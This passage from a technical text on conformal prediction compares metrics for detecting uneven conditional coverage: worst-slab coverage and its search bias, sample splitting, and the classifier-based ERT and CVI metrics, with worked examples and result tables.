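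### Confident errors and other measures of difficulty

Stability under noise reflects how the model responds to an image, so an image that the model consistently gets wrong will look easy. In a bin of 400 images, the prediction sets could miss the true label for 40 such images and contain it for the other 360, which would give exactly 90% coverage.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* describes a confident error on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The network gave its top label a probability of 1.0 on one image and 0.998 on another. It was right about the first, but ranked the second image's true label 27th. If its prediction for the second image also stayed the same under noise, T-CV would put both images among the easiest.

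A score that sorts cases imperfectly still reveals some of the undercoverage. In the opening example, if 60% of the cases in the worst-scoring fifth are hard, coverage in that fifth is 0.6 × 58% + 0.4 × 98% = 74%, so the analyst would find undercoverage but underestimate it, because coverage on the hard cases is only 58%.

*Softmax is not Enough* lists other difficulty scores, such as the variance of predictions across an ensemble of models, the variance of one network's predictions when parts of it are randomly switched off, and the error that a second model predicts. Ensemble variance can identify an image on which one network is confidently wrong, if the others disagree with it. However, models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake, and the image will then appear easy.

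The paper uses free energy, a quantity computed from the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The negative free energy was 32.5 for one of the two CIFAR-100 images and 14.1 for the other, although their top probabilities were almost identical. Across the whole test set, negative free energy also tended to fall as the true label ranked lower. The paper uses free energy to adjust the conformal scores, but an auditor could sort test cases by it instead.

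In regression, the natural difficulty score is the model's estimate of how noisy the outcome is. If the estimates are accurate, this score would separate easy from hard cases when all intervals have the same width. But if the method makes its intervals proportional to the estimated noise, sorting by that estimate is the same as sorting by interval width, so it adds nothing to size-stratified coverage.

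Jang and Lee tested both types of interval on predicting visual acuity from photographs of the retina. At the 80% level, T-CV across four networks was 18.5 to 21.1 points for constant-width intervals and 8.5 to 11.0 points for intervals scaled by the estimated noise, so coverage was clearly more even with scaling. But an easy bin with 100% coverage would by itself give a T-CV of 20 points at this level. As with SSCV, how far the hard cases were undercovered can't be determined from the scores alone.

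Human difficulty ratings don't depend on the model, so they can expose its confident errors. For example, radiologists could grade the difficulty of each scan before seeing the diagnosis. The main drawbacks are that ratings are expensive and that people and models find different images hard, so a network may still misclassify a scan that every radiologist reads correctly. The raters should also be different people from those who supplied the true labels. If the true label is a majority vote and difficulty is the amount of disagreement in the same vote, the bins again depend partly on the answer, and even a perfect method could appear to undercover the hard cases.

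## Coverage over the worst slab of feature space

Grouping test cases by attribute, set size or difficulty reveals failures only if the analyst has guessed roughly where they are. Cauchois and colleagues proposed worst-slab coverage (WSC), which is the lowest coverage an algorithm finds when it searches a very large number of slices of feature space. The search can find failures that nobody thought to look for, but it also finds clusters of misses that are due to chance.

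### How the search works

A slab is the space between two parallel planes. If each input x consists of d numerical features, a direction v (one weight per feature) and two limits a and b define the slab

$$S_{v,a,b}=\{x : a \le v^\top x \le b\},$$

where v^⊤x is the weighted sum of the features. For example, suppose the features are standardised age and blood pressure, and v = (0.8, 0.6). A patient with values of 1.5 and 0.5 has a weighted sum of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5. The slab from 1 to 2 contains this patient, along with younger patients whose blood pressure is high enough to give a similar sum.

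If n_S of the m test cases fall in the slab, WSC along a direction v is the lowest measured coverage of any slab that holds at least a fraction δ of the cases. The overall WSC is the minimum over a set V of directions:

$$\text{WSC}(v)=\min_{a<b}\left\{\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i\in S_{v,a,b}} Z_i \;:\; \frac{n_S}{m}\ge\delta\right\},\qquad \text{WSC}=\min_{v\in V}\text{WSC}(v)$$

Without the minimum size, a single missed case could form a slab with zero coverage. The computation has four steps:

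1. Draw a set of directions at random, often 1,000.
2. For each direction, compute the weighted sum for every test case and sort the cases by it.
3. Compute the coverage of every run of consecutive cases that contains at least a fraction δ of the data.
4. Take the lowest coverage over all runs and all directions.

Suppose ten test cases, sorted along one direction, give the sequence hit, hit, miss, hit, miss, miss, hit, hit, hit, hit. With δ = 0.3, a slab must contain at least three cases. No run of three has more than two misses, but the third through sixth cases include three misses, so WSC along this direction is 25%.

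The search can skip any run with at least twice the minimum number of cases, or about 2δ of the data. We can cut such a run into two permitted runs, and at least one of them will have coverage no higher than the whole.

If true coverage is below 90% in any slab, conditional coverage has failed, and the same is true for any group of inputs with the same set size. Slabs could in principle also show that conditional coverage holds, which set size can't, if we checked every direction and slabs of any size. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, coverage can be exactly 90% in all of them only if p(x) is 90% at almost every input. In practice, the minimum size δ, the finite number of directions and the finite test set limit the search.

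### Results on ImageNet

Cauchois and colleagues applied the metric to 10,000 ImageNet test photographs at the 90% level. They represented each image by the 1,536 numbers that the final layer of a neural network produces for it, rather than by raw pixels. They set δ = 0.2, so every slab held at least 2,000 images, and drew 1,000 random directions.

They compared the standard method, which uses one probability cut-off, with APS and with their own method, whose threshold varies with the input. Worst-slab coverage was higher than with the standard method by 3–5 percentage points for their method and 5–7 points for APS. They reported these results as distributions over the 1,000 directions, so the gains describe typical directions, not the single worst slab. Both methods also produced some very large sets. Theirs returned all 1,000 labels for about 2% of images, and APS returned at least 200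 labels for about 5%.

In another simulation with known p(x), Cauchois and colleagues found that the methods ranked in the same order by WSC as by true conditional coverage. But the simulated data had only two features, and 1,000 random directions cover the possible angles in two dimensions very closely.

### What the error bound allows

WSC is an estimate from a finite sample, and Cauchois and colleagues derived a bound on its error. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the measured and true coverage of every slab in the search differ by no more than

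$$K\sqrt{\frac{\min\{d,\,\log|V|\}\,\log m+t}{\delta m}}$$

Here |V| is the number of directions and K is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified.

In the ImageNet experiment, d is 1,536 and log 1,000 is 6.9, so the minimum is 6.9. The logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, and δm is 2,000. For 95% confidence, t = 3, and the square root is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6.9\times 9.2+3}{2{,}000}}\approx 0.18$$

The error term is about 18 percentage points before multiplying by K, so the bound is too loose to certify gaps of 3–7 points. Even if K were 1, reducing the error term to 3 points would take about half a million test images.

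The bound is very conservative because it holds for every slab at once and for any data distribution. For a single slab of 2,000 images chosen beforehand, the standard error at 90% coverage is only 0.7 points. All three methods were also evaluated on the same images and directions, so some of the noise cancels when we compare them. The gains are probably real, but the evidence for them comes from this comparison, not the bound.

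### Why searching lowers the result

The earlier sections showed that a minimum over 20 fixed groups is biased downwards, and WSC is a minimum over far more groups. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.2, each direction has about 32 million possible runs, although most overlap heavily.

Braun and colleagues set out the argument for slabs. In any sample, the lowest measured coverage is no higher than the measured coverage ĉ_s of any particular slab s. The same must be true of averages over repeated samples, so under perfect conditional coverage

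$$E\Big[\min_s \hat c_s\Big]\;\le\;\min_s E\big[\hat c_s\big]=1-\alpha$$

The left side is strictly smaller because, by chance, a different slab is worst in each sample. Braun and colleagues compare this to overfitting.

To measure the effect, they simulated features spread evenly between 0 and 1 and gave every case the same 80% chance of coverage. With 1,000 slabs and δ = 0.1, the average WSC fell as the number of features grew, even though the true coverage stayed at 80%. In a separate comparison with eight features and a 90% level, ideal prediction sets had a WSC of only 79%.

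With more features, the misses are more likely to cluster by chance along at least one of the 1,000 directions. If there is only one feature, every direction sorts the cases in the same order or its exact reverse. If there are hundreds, random directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each sorts the cases in an almost unrelated order.

Users of the metric can easily overlook this bias. *Metrics for Conditional Conformal Prediction*, part of the documentation for the Python library MAPIE, says that values well below the target reveal an undercovered slab and doesn't mention the bias. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* interprets such values the same way. This interpretation is correct for the true coverage of a slab, but not for the lowest of many estimates.

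### Searching and evaluating on separate cases

Romano and colleagues remove the bias by splitting the test data. They search for the worst slab in 25% of the cases, then measure its coverage on the other 75%. Those cases played no part in choosing the slab, so the analyst can treat the slab like any group fixed in advance and apply the exact intervals described earlier. If conditional coverage is perfect, the expected value of the measured coverage is the nominal level, however well the search worked.

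The experiments used 5,000 test cases and δ = 0.1. The search therefore used 1,250 cases, with at least 125 in each slab. The chosen slab would contain roughly 375 of the 3,750 evaluation cases, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points at 90% coverage.

The opening section's finding that APS kept its conditional coverage in a ten-class simulation, while the single cut-off did not, was measured with this version of WSC. The simulation was well suited to slabs because many random directions would separate its two groups of cases fairly well. One of its ten features was 1 for a fifth of the cases and −8 for the rest, while the other nine rarely went beyond ±3.

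Chen and Li also search and evaluate on separate cases, and *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, does the same. It splits the test set in half and searches along one feature at a time, considering only slabs that hold at least a fifth of the search data. Single-feature slabs are easy to describe, such as patients aged 60 to 70, but they can miss failures that depend on a combination of features, like the low coverage of older women in the earlier example.

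When there is a real failure, splitting the data tends to understate it. A search on part of the data will rarely find the exact slab with the lowest true coverage, so coverage on the held-out cases will tend to be higher than in that slab. On average, the in-sample estimate is below the true minimum over the chosen directions and the split estimate is above it.

### Should the in-sample version survive?

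Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe both versions in *Conformal Prediction Assessment* and prefer the in-sample one. They found that the split version often gave substantially higher values, frequently very close to the nominal level, and they argue that it may hide the local failures WSC is supposed to detect.

However, we would also expect coverage to return to 90% on fresh cases if the slab had looked bad only by chance. Their results on nine regression datasets help decide between these explanations. The table below shows the in-sample WSC, averaged over ten repetitions, for intervals of constant width and for intervals scaled by the estimated noise. Overall coverage was between 89.5% and 90.5% in every case.

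| Dataset | Test cases | WSC, constant width | WSC, scaled width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debutanizer (butane content) | 480 | 61.1% | 67.0% |
| Qsar (molecular activity) | 1,148 | 73.4% | 76.2% |
| Parkinsons (motor score) | 1,175 | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| Temperature | 1,518 | 74.2% | 77.8% |
| Computer (execution time) | 1,638 | 66.9% | 76.9% |
| Kin8nm (robot-arm kinematics) | 1,638 | 74.0% | 76.1% |
| Bike (hourly rentals) | 2,177 | 73.5% | 78.4% |
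| Miami (house prices) | 2,786 | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Meps (health expenditure) | 3,131 | 44.2% | 80.4% |

For the scaled intervals, WSC rises almost steadily with the number of test cases. Sampling noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. With 480 cases, WSC is 67%, or 23.0 points short of 90%. If that shortfall were pure noise, it would fall to about 9.5 points with 2,786 cases, and the actual figure is 9.6. The same calculation predicts all the other shortfalls in that column to within 1.5 points. WSC therefore seems to reflect mostly the size of the test set here, and 67% is probably not the coverage of a real group.

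The constant-width intervals are an exception to this pattern. On the health expenditure data, their WSC was 46 points below the nominal level, and noise would explain about 9 of those points. The scaled intervals scored 36 points higher on the same data and were a third shorter on average. So the in-sample version did detect a severe failure, by a margin too large for search bias to explain.

Zhou and colleagues have a stronger case when the test set is small. With 480 cases, a 25/75 split would leave 120 for the search. If δ were 0.1, the chosen slab might contain only 12 of those and about 36 of the evaluation cases, which gives the coverage estimate a standard error of 5 points. With so few cases, the split procedure could easily miss a real failure. But the in-sample figure is also least reliable when the test set is this small.

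An analyst can use all the data for the search and still account for chance by randomly shuffling the coverage indicators (hits and misses) among the test cases. This breaks any link between coverage and features while leaving the features and search directions unchanged. Repeating the search on 1,000 shuffled copies shows how low WSC falls by chance. If the real WSC is lower than in 95% of the copies, coverage is probably uneven. The test doesn't correct the WSC estimate, so the analyst still needs held-out cases to estimate coverage in the slab.

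### Failures that slabs dilute

Even with unlimited data, worst-slab coverage can understate a serious failure. Every slab must hold at least a fraction δ of the cases, so its coverage averages a small region of failures with the cases around it.

Suppose a region holds 4% of the data and has 40% coverage, while overall coverage is 90%. If coverage is uniform elsewhere, it must be (0.90 − 0.04 × 0.40)/0.96, or 92.1%. With δ = 0.1, the slab with the lowest coverage would contain the whole region and another 6% of the data:

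$$\frac{0.04\times 0.40+0.06\times 0.921}{0.10}\approx 0.71$$

The true WSC is therefore at least about 71%, even though the sets miss the answer for 60% of cases in the region. With δ = 0.2 the lower limit is 82%, and with δ = 0.05 it is 50%.

Smaller slabs dilute the failure less but contain fewer test cases, which makes the search noisier. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses slabs with about 20% of the data and requires at least 30 test cases in each. With 30 cases, the standard error at 90% coverage is 5.5 percentage points before the search adds any bias. Fixing δ before seeing the results prevents analysts from picking the value that suits their conclusion.

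The figure of 71% also depends on a slab fitting tightly around the region, which the region's shape may prevent. Suppose two features are spread evenly over a square, and the region is a smaller square at the centre with sides a fifth as long, so that it again holds 4% of the data. A straight line across the large square lies inside the small one for at most a fifth of its length, so at most a fifth of the cases in any slab belong to the region. Coverage in the slab is then at least 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.921, or 82%, whatever the slab's direction and however small δ is.

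### Dimension, categories and embeddings

With many features, random directions may also be poorly aligned with the direction along which coverage fails. Suppose there are 100 independent, normally distributed features, and the undercovered region consists of the 4% of cases with the highest values of one of them. A slab along that feature would have 71% coverage. Among 1,000 random directions, the best typically has a correlation of only about 0.34 with that feature. The top 10% of cases along this direction have about 86% coverage, and with a few thousand test cases the search can produce a figure that low by chance. Also searching along each individual feature would solve the problem in this example, but not when the failure depends on several features at once.

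The units of the features matter too. If a dataset records income in dollars and age in years, almost every random direction sorts people by income. Standardising the features first gives them comparable influence.

Braun and colleagues note that WSC does not adapt well to categorical data. If an analyst codes three hospitals as 1, 2 and 3, any slab along that feature that contains hospitals 1 and 3 must also contain 2, even though the numbering is arbitrary. Giving each hospital its own yes-or-no feature removes the artificial order. But a random direction still mixes the hospital with all the other features, and no slab can isolate a hospital with less than a fraction δ of the patients. For such categories, computing coverage by group is simpler and more reliable.

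Images and text need an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model computes for each input. Different embeddings arrange the same images differently, so they can give different WSC values for the same prediction sets. If the embedding comes from the classifier under test, an image that it confidently misclassifies will tend to lie among images of the class it wrongly predicts. If most of those images are easy, the slab's average coverage hides the error. An embedding from an independent model may separate the misclassified image from the easy ones.

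The choice of embedding can also favour a method. In the ImageNet experiment, Cauchois and colleagues fitted their method's variable threshold to the same 1,536 features that defined the slabs. This could have given their method an advantage, although APS, which didn't use those features to set its threshold, improved coverage more.

### Comparing methods

WSC ignores overcoverage, which *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) describes as a weakness. The paper proposes a two-sided variant, WSCG, that penalises coverage above or below the nominal level. But as with SSCV, the one-sided version is better suited to finding undercoverage, provided that analysts also report average set size. On photographs of several objects, for example, one method that Cauchois and colleagues tested reached the required coverage with sets so large that they were essentially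 uninformative.

Comparisons are also difficult because the search usually selects a different slab for each method. Suppose that it finds slab 1 for method A and slab 2 for method B, and that coverage on held-out cases is as follows:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Slab 1 (mostly older patients) | 78% | 89% |
| Slab 2 (mostly younger patients) | 91% | 80% |

Worst-slab coverage (WSC) is 78% for method A and 80% for method B, but switching from A to B would raise coverage by 11 points in slab 1 and lower it by 11 points in slab 2. The two WSC values don't reveal this, so the analyst should measure every method on every slab that the search selects. Comparing the features of the cases inside each slab with those of the remaining cases then shows which patients each method undercovers.

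## Training a classifier to predict the misses

Worst-slab coverage only covers regions of one shape. A more flexible approach is to train a classifier to predict the coverage indicator Z from the features. If coverage is 90% at every input, the features give no information about which cases the prediction sets will miss, so no classifier can beat a constant guess of 90%. If a classifier does beat it on cases outside its training data, by more than chance would explain, then conditional coverage has failed. Braun and colleagues' metric, the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT), measures how much better the classifier does than the constant guess.

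### The definition and the lower bound

The comparison needs a loss ℓ(q, z), which is the penalty for predicting a coverage probability of q when the indicator turns out to be z. The loss must be proper, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest when q is the true probability. Squared error, (q − z)², is one example. ERT is then the expected loss of the constant guess minus the expected loss of the true conditional coverage:

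$$\text{ERT}=E\big[\ell(1-\alpha,Z)\big]-E\big[\ell(p(X),Z)\big]$$

Nobody knows p(x) in practice, so the analyst puts a trained classifier h in its place:

$$\text{ERT}(h)=E\big[\ell(1-\alpha,Z)\big]-E\big[\ell(h(X),Z)\big]\;\le\;\text{ERT}$$

The inequality holds because the loss is proper. At every input, predicting p(x) gives the lowest expected loss, so replacing it with h(x) cannot decrease the amount subtracted.

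With squared error we can see exactly how much a poor classifier costs. The expected loss of predicting q at input x is (q − p(x))² + p(x)(1 − p(x)). The second term is the same for every prediction, so it cancels, which leaves

$$L_2\text{-ERT}(h)=E\big[(p(X)-(1-\alpha))^2\big]-E\big[(h(X)-p(X))^2\big].$$

The first term is the true mean squared deviation from the nominal level, and the second is the classifier's mean squared error. The score is negative if the classifier's errors are larger than the deviations it is supposed to find.

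Braun and colleagues state that the bound holds in expectation when the analyst scores the classifier on held-out data. An estimate from a finite test set can still exceed the true value by chance.

### The absolute version

Braun and colleagues recommend L1-ERT as the default because it is much easier to estimate than L2-ERT. Its target is the average absolute deviation, E|p(X) − (1−α)|, which is also the target of the weighted coverage gap. Its loss is zero for the constant guess, and the estimate from m test cases simplifies to

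$$L_1\text{-ERT}(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{sgn}\big(h(X_i)-(1-\alpha)\big)\,\big(Z_i-(1-\alpha)\big),$$

where sgn is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. This is Duchi's identity from the opening section with a weighting function that the classifier has learned. Only the side of the nominal level matters. At the 90% level, a case that the classifier places above 90% adds 0.1 if the set covers it and subtracts 0.9 if the set misses. For a case placed below 90%, the signs are reversed.

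In the opening example, coverage is 98% for the easy 80% of cases and 58% for the hard 20%. A classifier that separates them perfectly gives an L1-ERT of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 32 = 12.8 points. If the classifier instead predicts coverage below 90% for a fifth of the cases, but only 60% of these are hard, coverage is 74% in this fifth and 94% in the rest. L1-ERT is then 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.4 points, half the true value. When overall coverage is 90%, the average deviation can be at most 18 points, and it reaches that maximum only if every input has coverage of either 0% or 100%.

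The L1-ERT calculation resembles a weighted coverage gap with two groups. Chance deviations inflate the coverage gap but cancel on average in L1-ERT, because the classifier fixes the sign of each term using other data. Under perfect conditional coverage, the standard error is roughly 0.3/√m for m test cases, or 0.8 points with 1,500 cases and 1.3 points with 500.

### Cross-validation and the split into under- and overcoverage

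Setting aside a separate training set for the classifier would waste test cases. Braun and colleagues use cross-validation instead:

1. Record Z for every test case and divide the cases at random into k folds of about equal size (they use five).
2. For each fold, train a classifier to predict Z from the features, using only the other folds.
3. On each case in the held-out fold, subtract the classifier's loss from the loss of the constant guess 1−α.
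4. Average these differences over all test cases.

Every case contributes to the estimate, and no classifier is scored on a case from its own training data.

To isolate undercoverage, the analyst lowers every prediction above the nominal level to that level and recalculates ERT. Raising every prediction below the nominal level to that level instead isolates overcoverage, and the two parts add up to the total ERT. Braun and colleagues checked this with ideal sets that had 90% coverage at every input, against a nominal level of 80%. As expected, they found about 10 points of overcoverage and almost no undercoverage.

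When overall coverage is correct, the split adds no information to L1-ERT because each part is half the total, as with the weighted coverage gap. The split is more useful for L2-ERT, which uses squared error. In the opening example, L2-ERT is 0.0256, and the hard cases account for 80% of it.

### Eight features, one of which matters

Braun and colleagues compared ERT with the older metrics on simulated data with eight features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome is normal with mean zero, and its standard deviation depends only on the first feature, rising from 0.5 at zero to 2.5 at either extreme. They tested two kinds of 90% interval. The first came from standard conformal prediction with 3,000 calibration cases and had the same width everywhere. Its coverage was nearly 100% in the middle of the first feature's range and about two thirds at the ends. The second was the ideal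 interval, calculated from the true distribution. With 1,500 test cases, the metrics were as follows:

| Metric | Constant-width intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| True average deviation | 9.8 points | 0 |
| L1-ERT | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| L2-ERT | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Feature-stratified coverage (clusters) | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Coverage gap, plain and weighted | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
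| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| Deviation across outcome groups | 34.1 points | 18.6 points |
| Size-stratified violation | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Correlation of size and coverage | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| HSIC of size and coverage | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Only the two versions of ERT are correct in both columns. The standard deviation of L1-ERT over repeated runs was 0.7 points for the constant-width intervals and 0.9 for the ideal ones, so 9.1 is far outside the noise and −0.5 is well within it. The older metrics fail in the ways that earlier sections described. Those based on clusters barely distinguish the two methods, while worst-slab coverage and the outcome groups indicate a failure in both. The metrics based on set size do not detect the real failure, and two of them give the ideal intervals the worse score.

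More test data did not quickly fix the older metrics. With 5,000 test cases, the coverage gap was still nearly the same for both methods, and with 50,000, worst-slab coverage still indicated that the ideal intervals failed.

This simulation puts clustering at a disadvantage because k-means gives the seven irrelevant features as much influence as the one that matters. Dividing the first feature into ten bins would have revealed the undercoverage, but the analyst would have had to know which feature to bin.

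In a further test, Braun and colleagues scattered the difficult cases by tripling the noise in ten narrow strips of the first feature, each holding 2% of the data. Coverage was about 57% in the strips and 98% elsewhere, almost the same as in the opening example. Because the strips are so narrow, any slab that holds a tenth of the data has a true coverage of at least about 85%. With 3,000 test cases, boosted decision trees detected the separate drops in coverage, but clustering did not.

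Results from another group suggest that the advantage carries over to real data. Chen and Li estimated the mean squared deviation of ordinary conformal intervals on eight datasets, using both clusters and L2-ERT. The L2-ERT estimate was larger on seven datasets and almost equal to the cluster estimate on the eighth, naval propulsion. On data about the speed of matrix multiplication on graphics chips, the estimate was 0.0219 with L2-ERT and 0.0039 with clusters. Since L2-ERT tends to underestimate this quantity, the cluster estimate was probably over 80% too low.

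### How much the choice of classifier matters

A partition into groups is a simple classifier that predicts each group's average coverage, so Braun and colleagues could compare it directly with stronger ones. They took the eight largest regression datasets from TabArena, a benchmark for tabular data, and built constant-width 90% intervals. They computed ERT with seven classifiers on test sets of various sizes. The table shows each classifier's ERT as a share of the largest ERT that any classifier found on the same dataset at any test size, averaged over datasets and test sizes.

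| Classifier | L1-ERT | L2-ERT | Seconds per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv1.1 (pretrained network) | 72.7% | 54.0% | 16.0 (GPU) |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 (pretrained network) | 72.1% | 49.7% | 9.2 (GPU) |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 70.3% | 49.0% | 20.2 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 68.9% | 46.4% | 2.4 |
| Random forest | 67.3% | 36.9% | 4.4 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 66.5% | 30.3% | 3.4 |
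| Partition by k-means | 33.7% | 10.5% | 0.2 |

The partition detected roughly half as much L1-ERT as each of the other classifiers, and at most about a third as much L2-ERT. It used roughly the fourth root of the number of test cases as its number of clusters, or about six for 1,500 cases, so a better-chosen partition might do somewhat better. The other six classifiers differ little in L1-ERT, and Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM because it is fast and needs no graphics processor.

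The percentages are lower for L2-ERT because it requires accurate probabilities, whereas L1-ERT only requires probabilities on the correct side of 90%. The true deviation on these datasets is unknown, so the best classifier's 73% can't be read as the share of it that the classifier finds. The 73% is also an average that includes small test sets, where every classifier finds less.

ERT is a lower bound, so trying many classifiers can tighten it, but the largest of several noisy estimates is biased upwards. If ten classifiers gave independent estimates under perfect coverage, each with a standard error of 0.8 points, the largest would average about 1.2 points. Estimates from the same test cases are correlated, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The analyst can avoid the bias by choosing the classifier within the training folds.

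### The Conditional Validity Index

Zhou and colleagues also train a classifier to predict Z, but they use its predictions differently. Their Conditional Validity Index (CVI) treats the predictions as if they were the true conditional coverage and averages their distances from the nominal level:

$$\text{CVI}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|h(X_i)-(1-\alpha)\big|$$

Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. Zhou and colleagues use half the data to build the prediction intervals and the other half to train the classifier. They use cross-validation to choose the classifier from logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and nearest-neighbour methods. They then adjust its probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve relating predicted to observed coverage. They repeat the procedure over five random splits and average the results.

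CVI is the sum of an undercoverage part, from predictions below the nominal level, and an overcoverage part, from predictions above it. Zhou and colleagues also report the share of cases with predicted undercoverage and the average shortfall among them. In the opening example, correct predictions would give a share of 20% and an average shortfall of 32 points, which multiply to give the undercoverage part of CVI, 6.4 points. Reporting the share and the shortfall separately is more informative, since a mild shortfall spread over many cases could produce the same 6.4 points. They also plot the predictions in increasing order, so a small group with very low coverage appears as a sharp drop at the left of the curve.

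Zhou and colleagues prove that CVI is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true average deviation as the sample sizes grow. The proof assumes that the method's coverage function converges with more training data and that the classifier's largest error over all inputs shrinks to zero. The second assumption is harder to satisfy because, as they acknowledge, learning p(x) for an arbitrary method can be as hard as learning the whole distribution of outcomes at each input.

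They argue that it is often much easier, and give a simulation with up to 200 features. With 50 features and 500 evaluation cases, the estimated coverage was off by 2.4 points on average. However, coverage depended mainly on one feature, and they estimated coverage by smoothing over that feature alone. The simulation therefore shows that p(x) can be a simple function, but it doesn't show that a classifier would find the relevant feature among 200.

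Their main simulations tested whether CVI ranks methods correctly. They compared nine ways of building prediction intervals in four settings with ten features and 2,000 cases. The CVI rankings agreed well with rankings by true conditional coverage, with a weighted rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate experiment, rankings were unreliable with small samples, and they recommend at least 400 evaluation cases.

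The classifier also showed where coverage failed on real hourly bicycle rental data. Constant-width intervals had close to 90% coverage overall, but coverage fell below 60% in rush hours on warm days and was too high at night. Intervals built from estimated quantiles largely removed the rush-hour shortfall, and CVI ranked them first of the three methods compared.

Zhou and colleagues also checked the classifier's predictions on nine real datasets. When they grouped cases by predicted coverage, the average gap between predicted and observed coverage was typically below one percentage point. They recognise that this is a weak test, because a classifier that predicts the overall coverage for every case would pass it without detecting any differences in coverage between cases.

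### When the classifier overfits

An overfitted classifier finds patterns that exist only by chance in its training data. This affects the plug-in estimate and the lower bound in opposite ways. Suppose that true coverage is 90% at every input, so the correct answer is zero. The table gives the expected value of each metric on fresh cases for three classifiers:

| Classifier | CVI | L1-ERT | L2-ERT |
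|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 90% for every case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictions scatter around 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points | about 4 points | 0 | −0.0025 |
| Copies Z from the most similar training case | 18 points | 0 | −0.09 |

The third classifier predicts 100% coverage for nine cases in ten and 0% for the tenth. Its CVI is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 points, the largest possible when overall coverage is 90%, even though nothing is wrong with the prediction sets. Its predictions are unrelated to the actual misses, so L1-ERT averages zero and L2-ERT is negative.

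Zhou and colleagues compute the CVI for each split on the same cases that trained the classifier, which increases the risk of overfitting. Cross-validated tuning and isotonic regression reduce that risk. Averaging over five splits reduces the noise but not the bias, because all five values are biased in the same direction.

*V-ECE* (2026) proves a similar result for calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Fitting a correction on held-out data gives a lower bound on this error in expectation, but choosing the function on the evaluation cases biases the estimate upwards.

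The upward bias in CVI matters less for ranking methods, since all of them share some of it. ERT is safer for measuring how large the failure is. An analyst can also compute both from the same cross-validated predictions. On average, CVI minus L1-ERT is the amount by which the classifier exaggerates the distance from the nominal level, so a large difference suggests overfitting.

### What a value near zero means

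L1-ERT can be close to zero either because coverage is even or because the classifier is too weak to find the unevenness. In the eight-feature simulation, coverage is lowest at both ends of the first feature's range. Ordinary logistic regression can only fit a trend that rises or falls along each feature, so it would predict nearly the same coverage everywhere and give an L1-ERT of about zero, even though the true deviation is 9.8 points. Zhou and colleagues observed a similar failure in their nonlinear setting, where logistic regression missed the local undercoverage and ranked methods much less accurately.

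Even a capable network can give inconclusive results. Braun and colleagues also define KL-ERT, which uses logarithmic loss and therefore penalises confident errors heavily. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, L1-ERT was about 15 points for both conformal methods they tested, but KL-ERT was around −0.2. The negative values reflect overconfident predictions of Z and are not evidence of good coverage.

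On CIFAR-100 the two versions disagreed in the opposite direction. For LAC, L1-ERT was only 0.7 points, but KL-ERT was 0.409. Braun and colleagues attribute this to LAC's empty sets, which have zero coverage and carry more weight under logarithmic loss, but that can't fully explain it. At a nominal level of 99%, the divergence that KL-ERT estimates is at most 4.65 times the absolute deviation, and the limit is lower at levels between 50% and 99%. A KL-ERT of 0.409 therefore implies an average deviation of at least 8 points. Either L1-ERT missed nearly all of that deviation, or one of the two published figures is wrong.

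To test a classifier's power, an analyst can plant a failure by changing a known share of the hits in one region of feature space to misses, then rerun the procedure. If L1-ERT barely changes, a low value on the original data is weak evidence that coverage is even. A successful test shows only that the classifier can find failures like the planted one, and no classifier can find a failure that depends on information missing from its features.

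### Rare failures

L1-ERT has a further weakness that a better classifier cannot fix. It is an average over the population, so a severe failure in a small group hardly affects it. Suppose that the prediction sets never contain the true answer for 1% of cases, that coverage is the same for everyone else, and that overall coverage is 90%. Coverage for the other 99% must be 0.90/0.99, or 90.9%, and the true L1 value is

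$$0.01\times 0.90+0.99\times 0.009\approx 0.018.$$

A perfect classifier would therefore give an L1-ERT of 1.8 points. It would give the same value if half the population had 91.8% coverage and the other half 88.2%, a difference few users would worry about.

Squared error separates the two situations, since the L2 value is about 25 times larger for the group that is never covered (0.0082) than for the mild unevenness (0.0003). Braun and colleagues' results on a dataset of computer processor activity show that choosing L2 over L1 can also change how real methods compare. A method designed to minimise interval size had a lower L1-ERT than constant-width intervals (8.6 points against 9.6), but a higher L2-ERT (0.031 against 0.019) and lower worst-slab coverage (57% against 68%). Its deviations were smaller on average but apparently more concentrated, so an analyst who looked only at L1-ERT would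 have preferred the method with the more severe failures.

The analyst can also use the classifier's predictions to find a small undercovered group, by sorting the test cases by their cross-validated predictions and measuring coverage among the lowest 1% or 5%. These shares must be fixed in advance. With 1,500 test cases, the group that is never covered contains about 15. If the classifier ranked exactly these cases lowest, their measured coverage would be 0 out of 15, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0% to 22%. This would be strong evidence of undercoverage, even though L1-ERT is only 1.8 points.

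But finding the group is much harder. In five-fold cross-validation, each classifier would train on about 12 of these cases, along with roughly 108 misses from the rest of the population. Unless the features clearly distinguish the group, the classifier will probably not learn to recognise it.

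## Rolling coverage per group in online use

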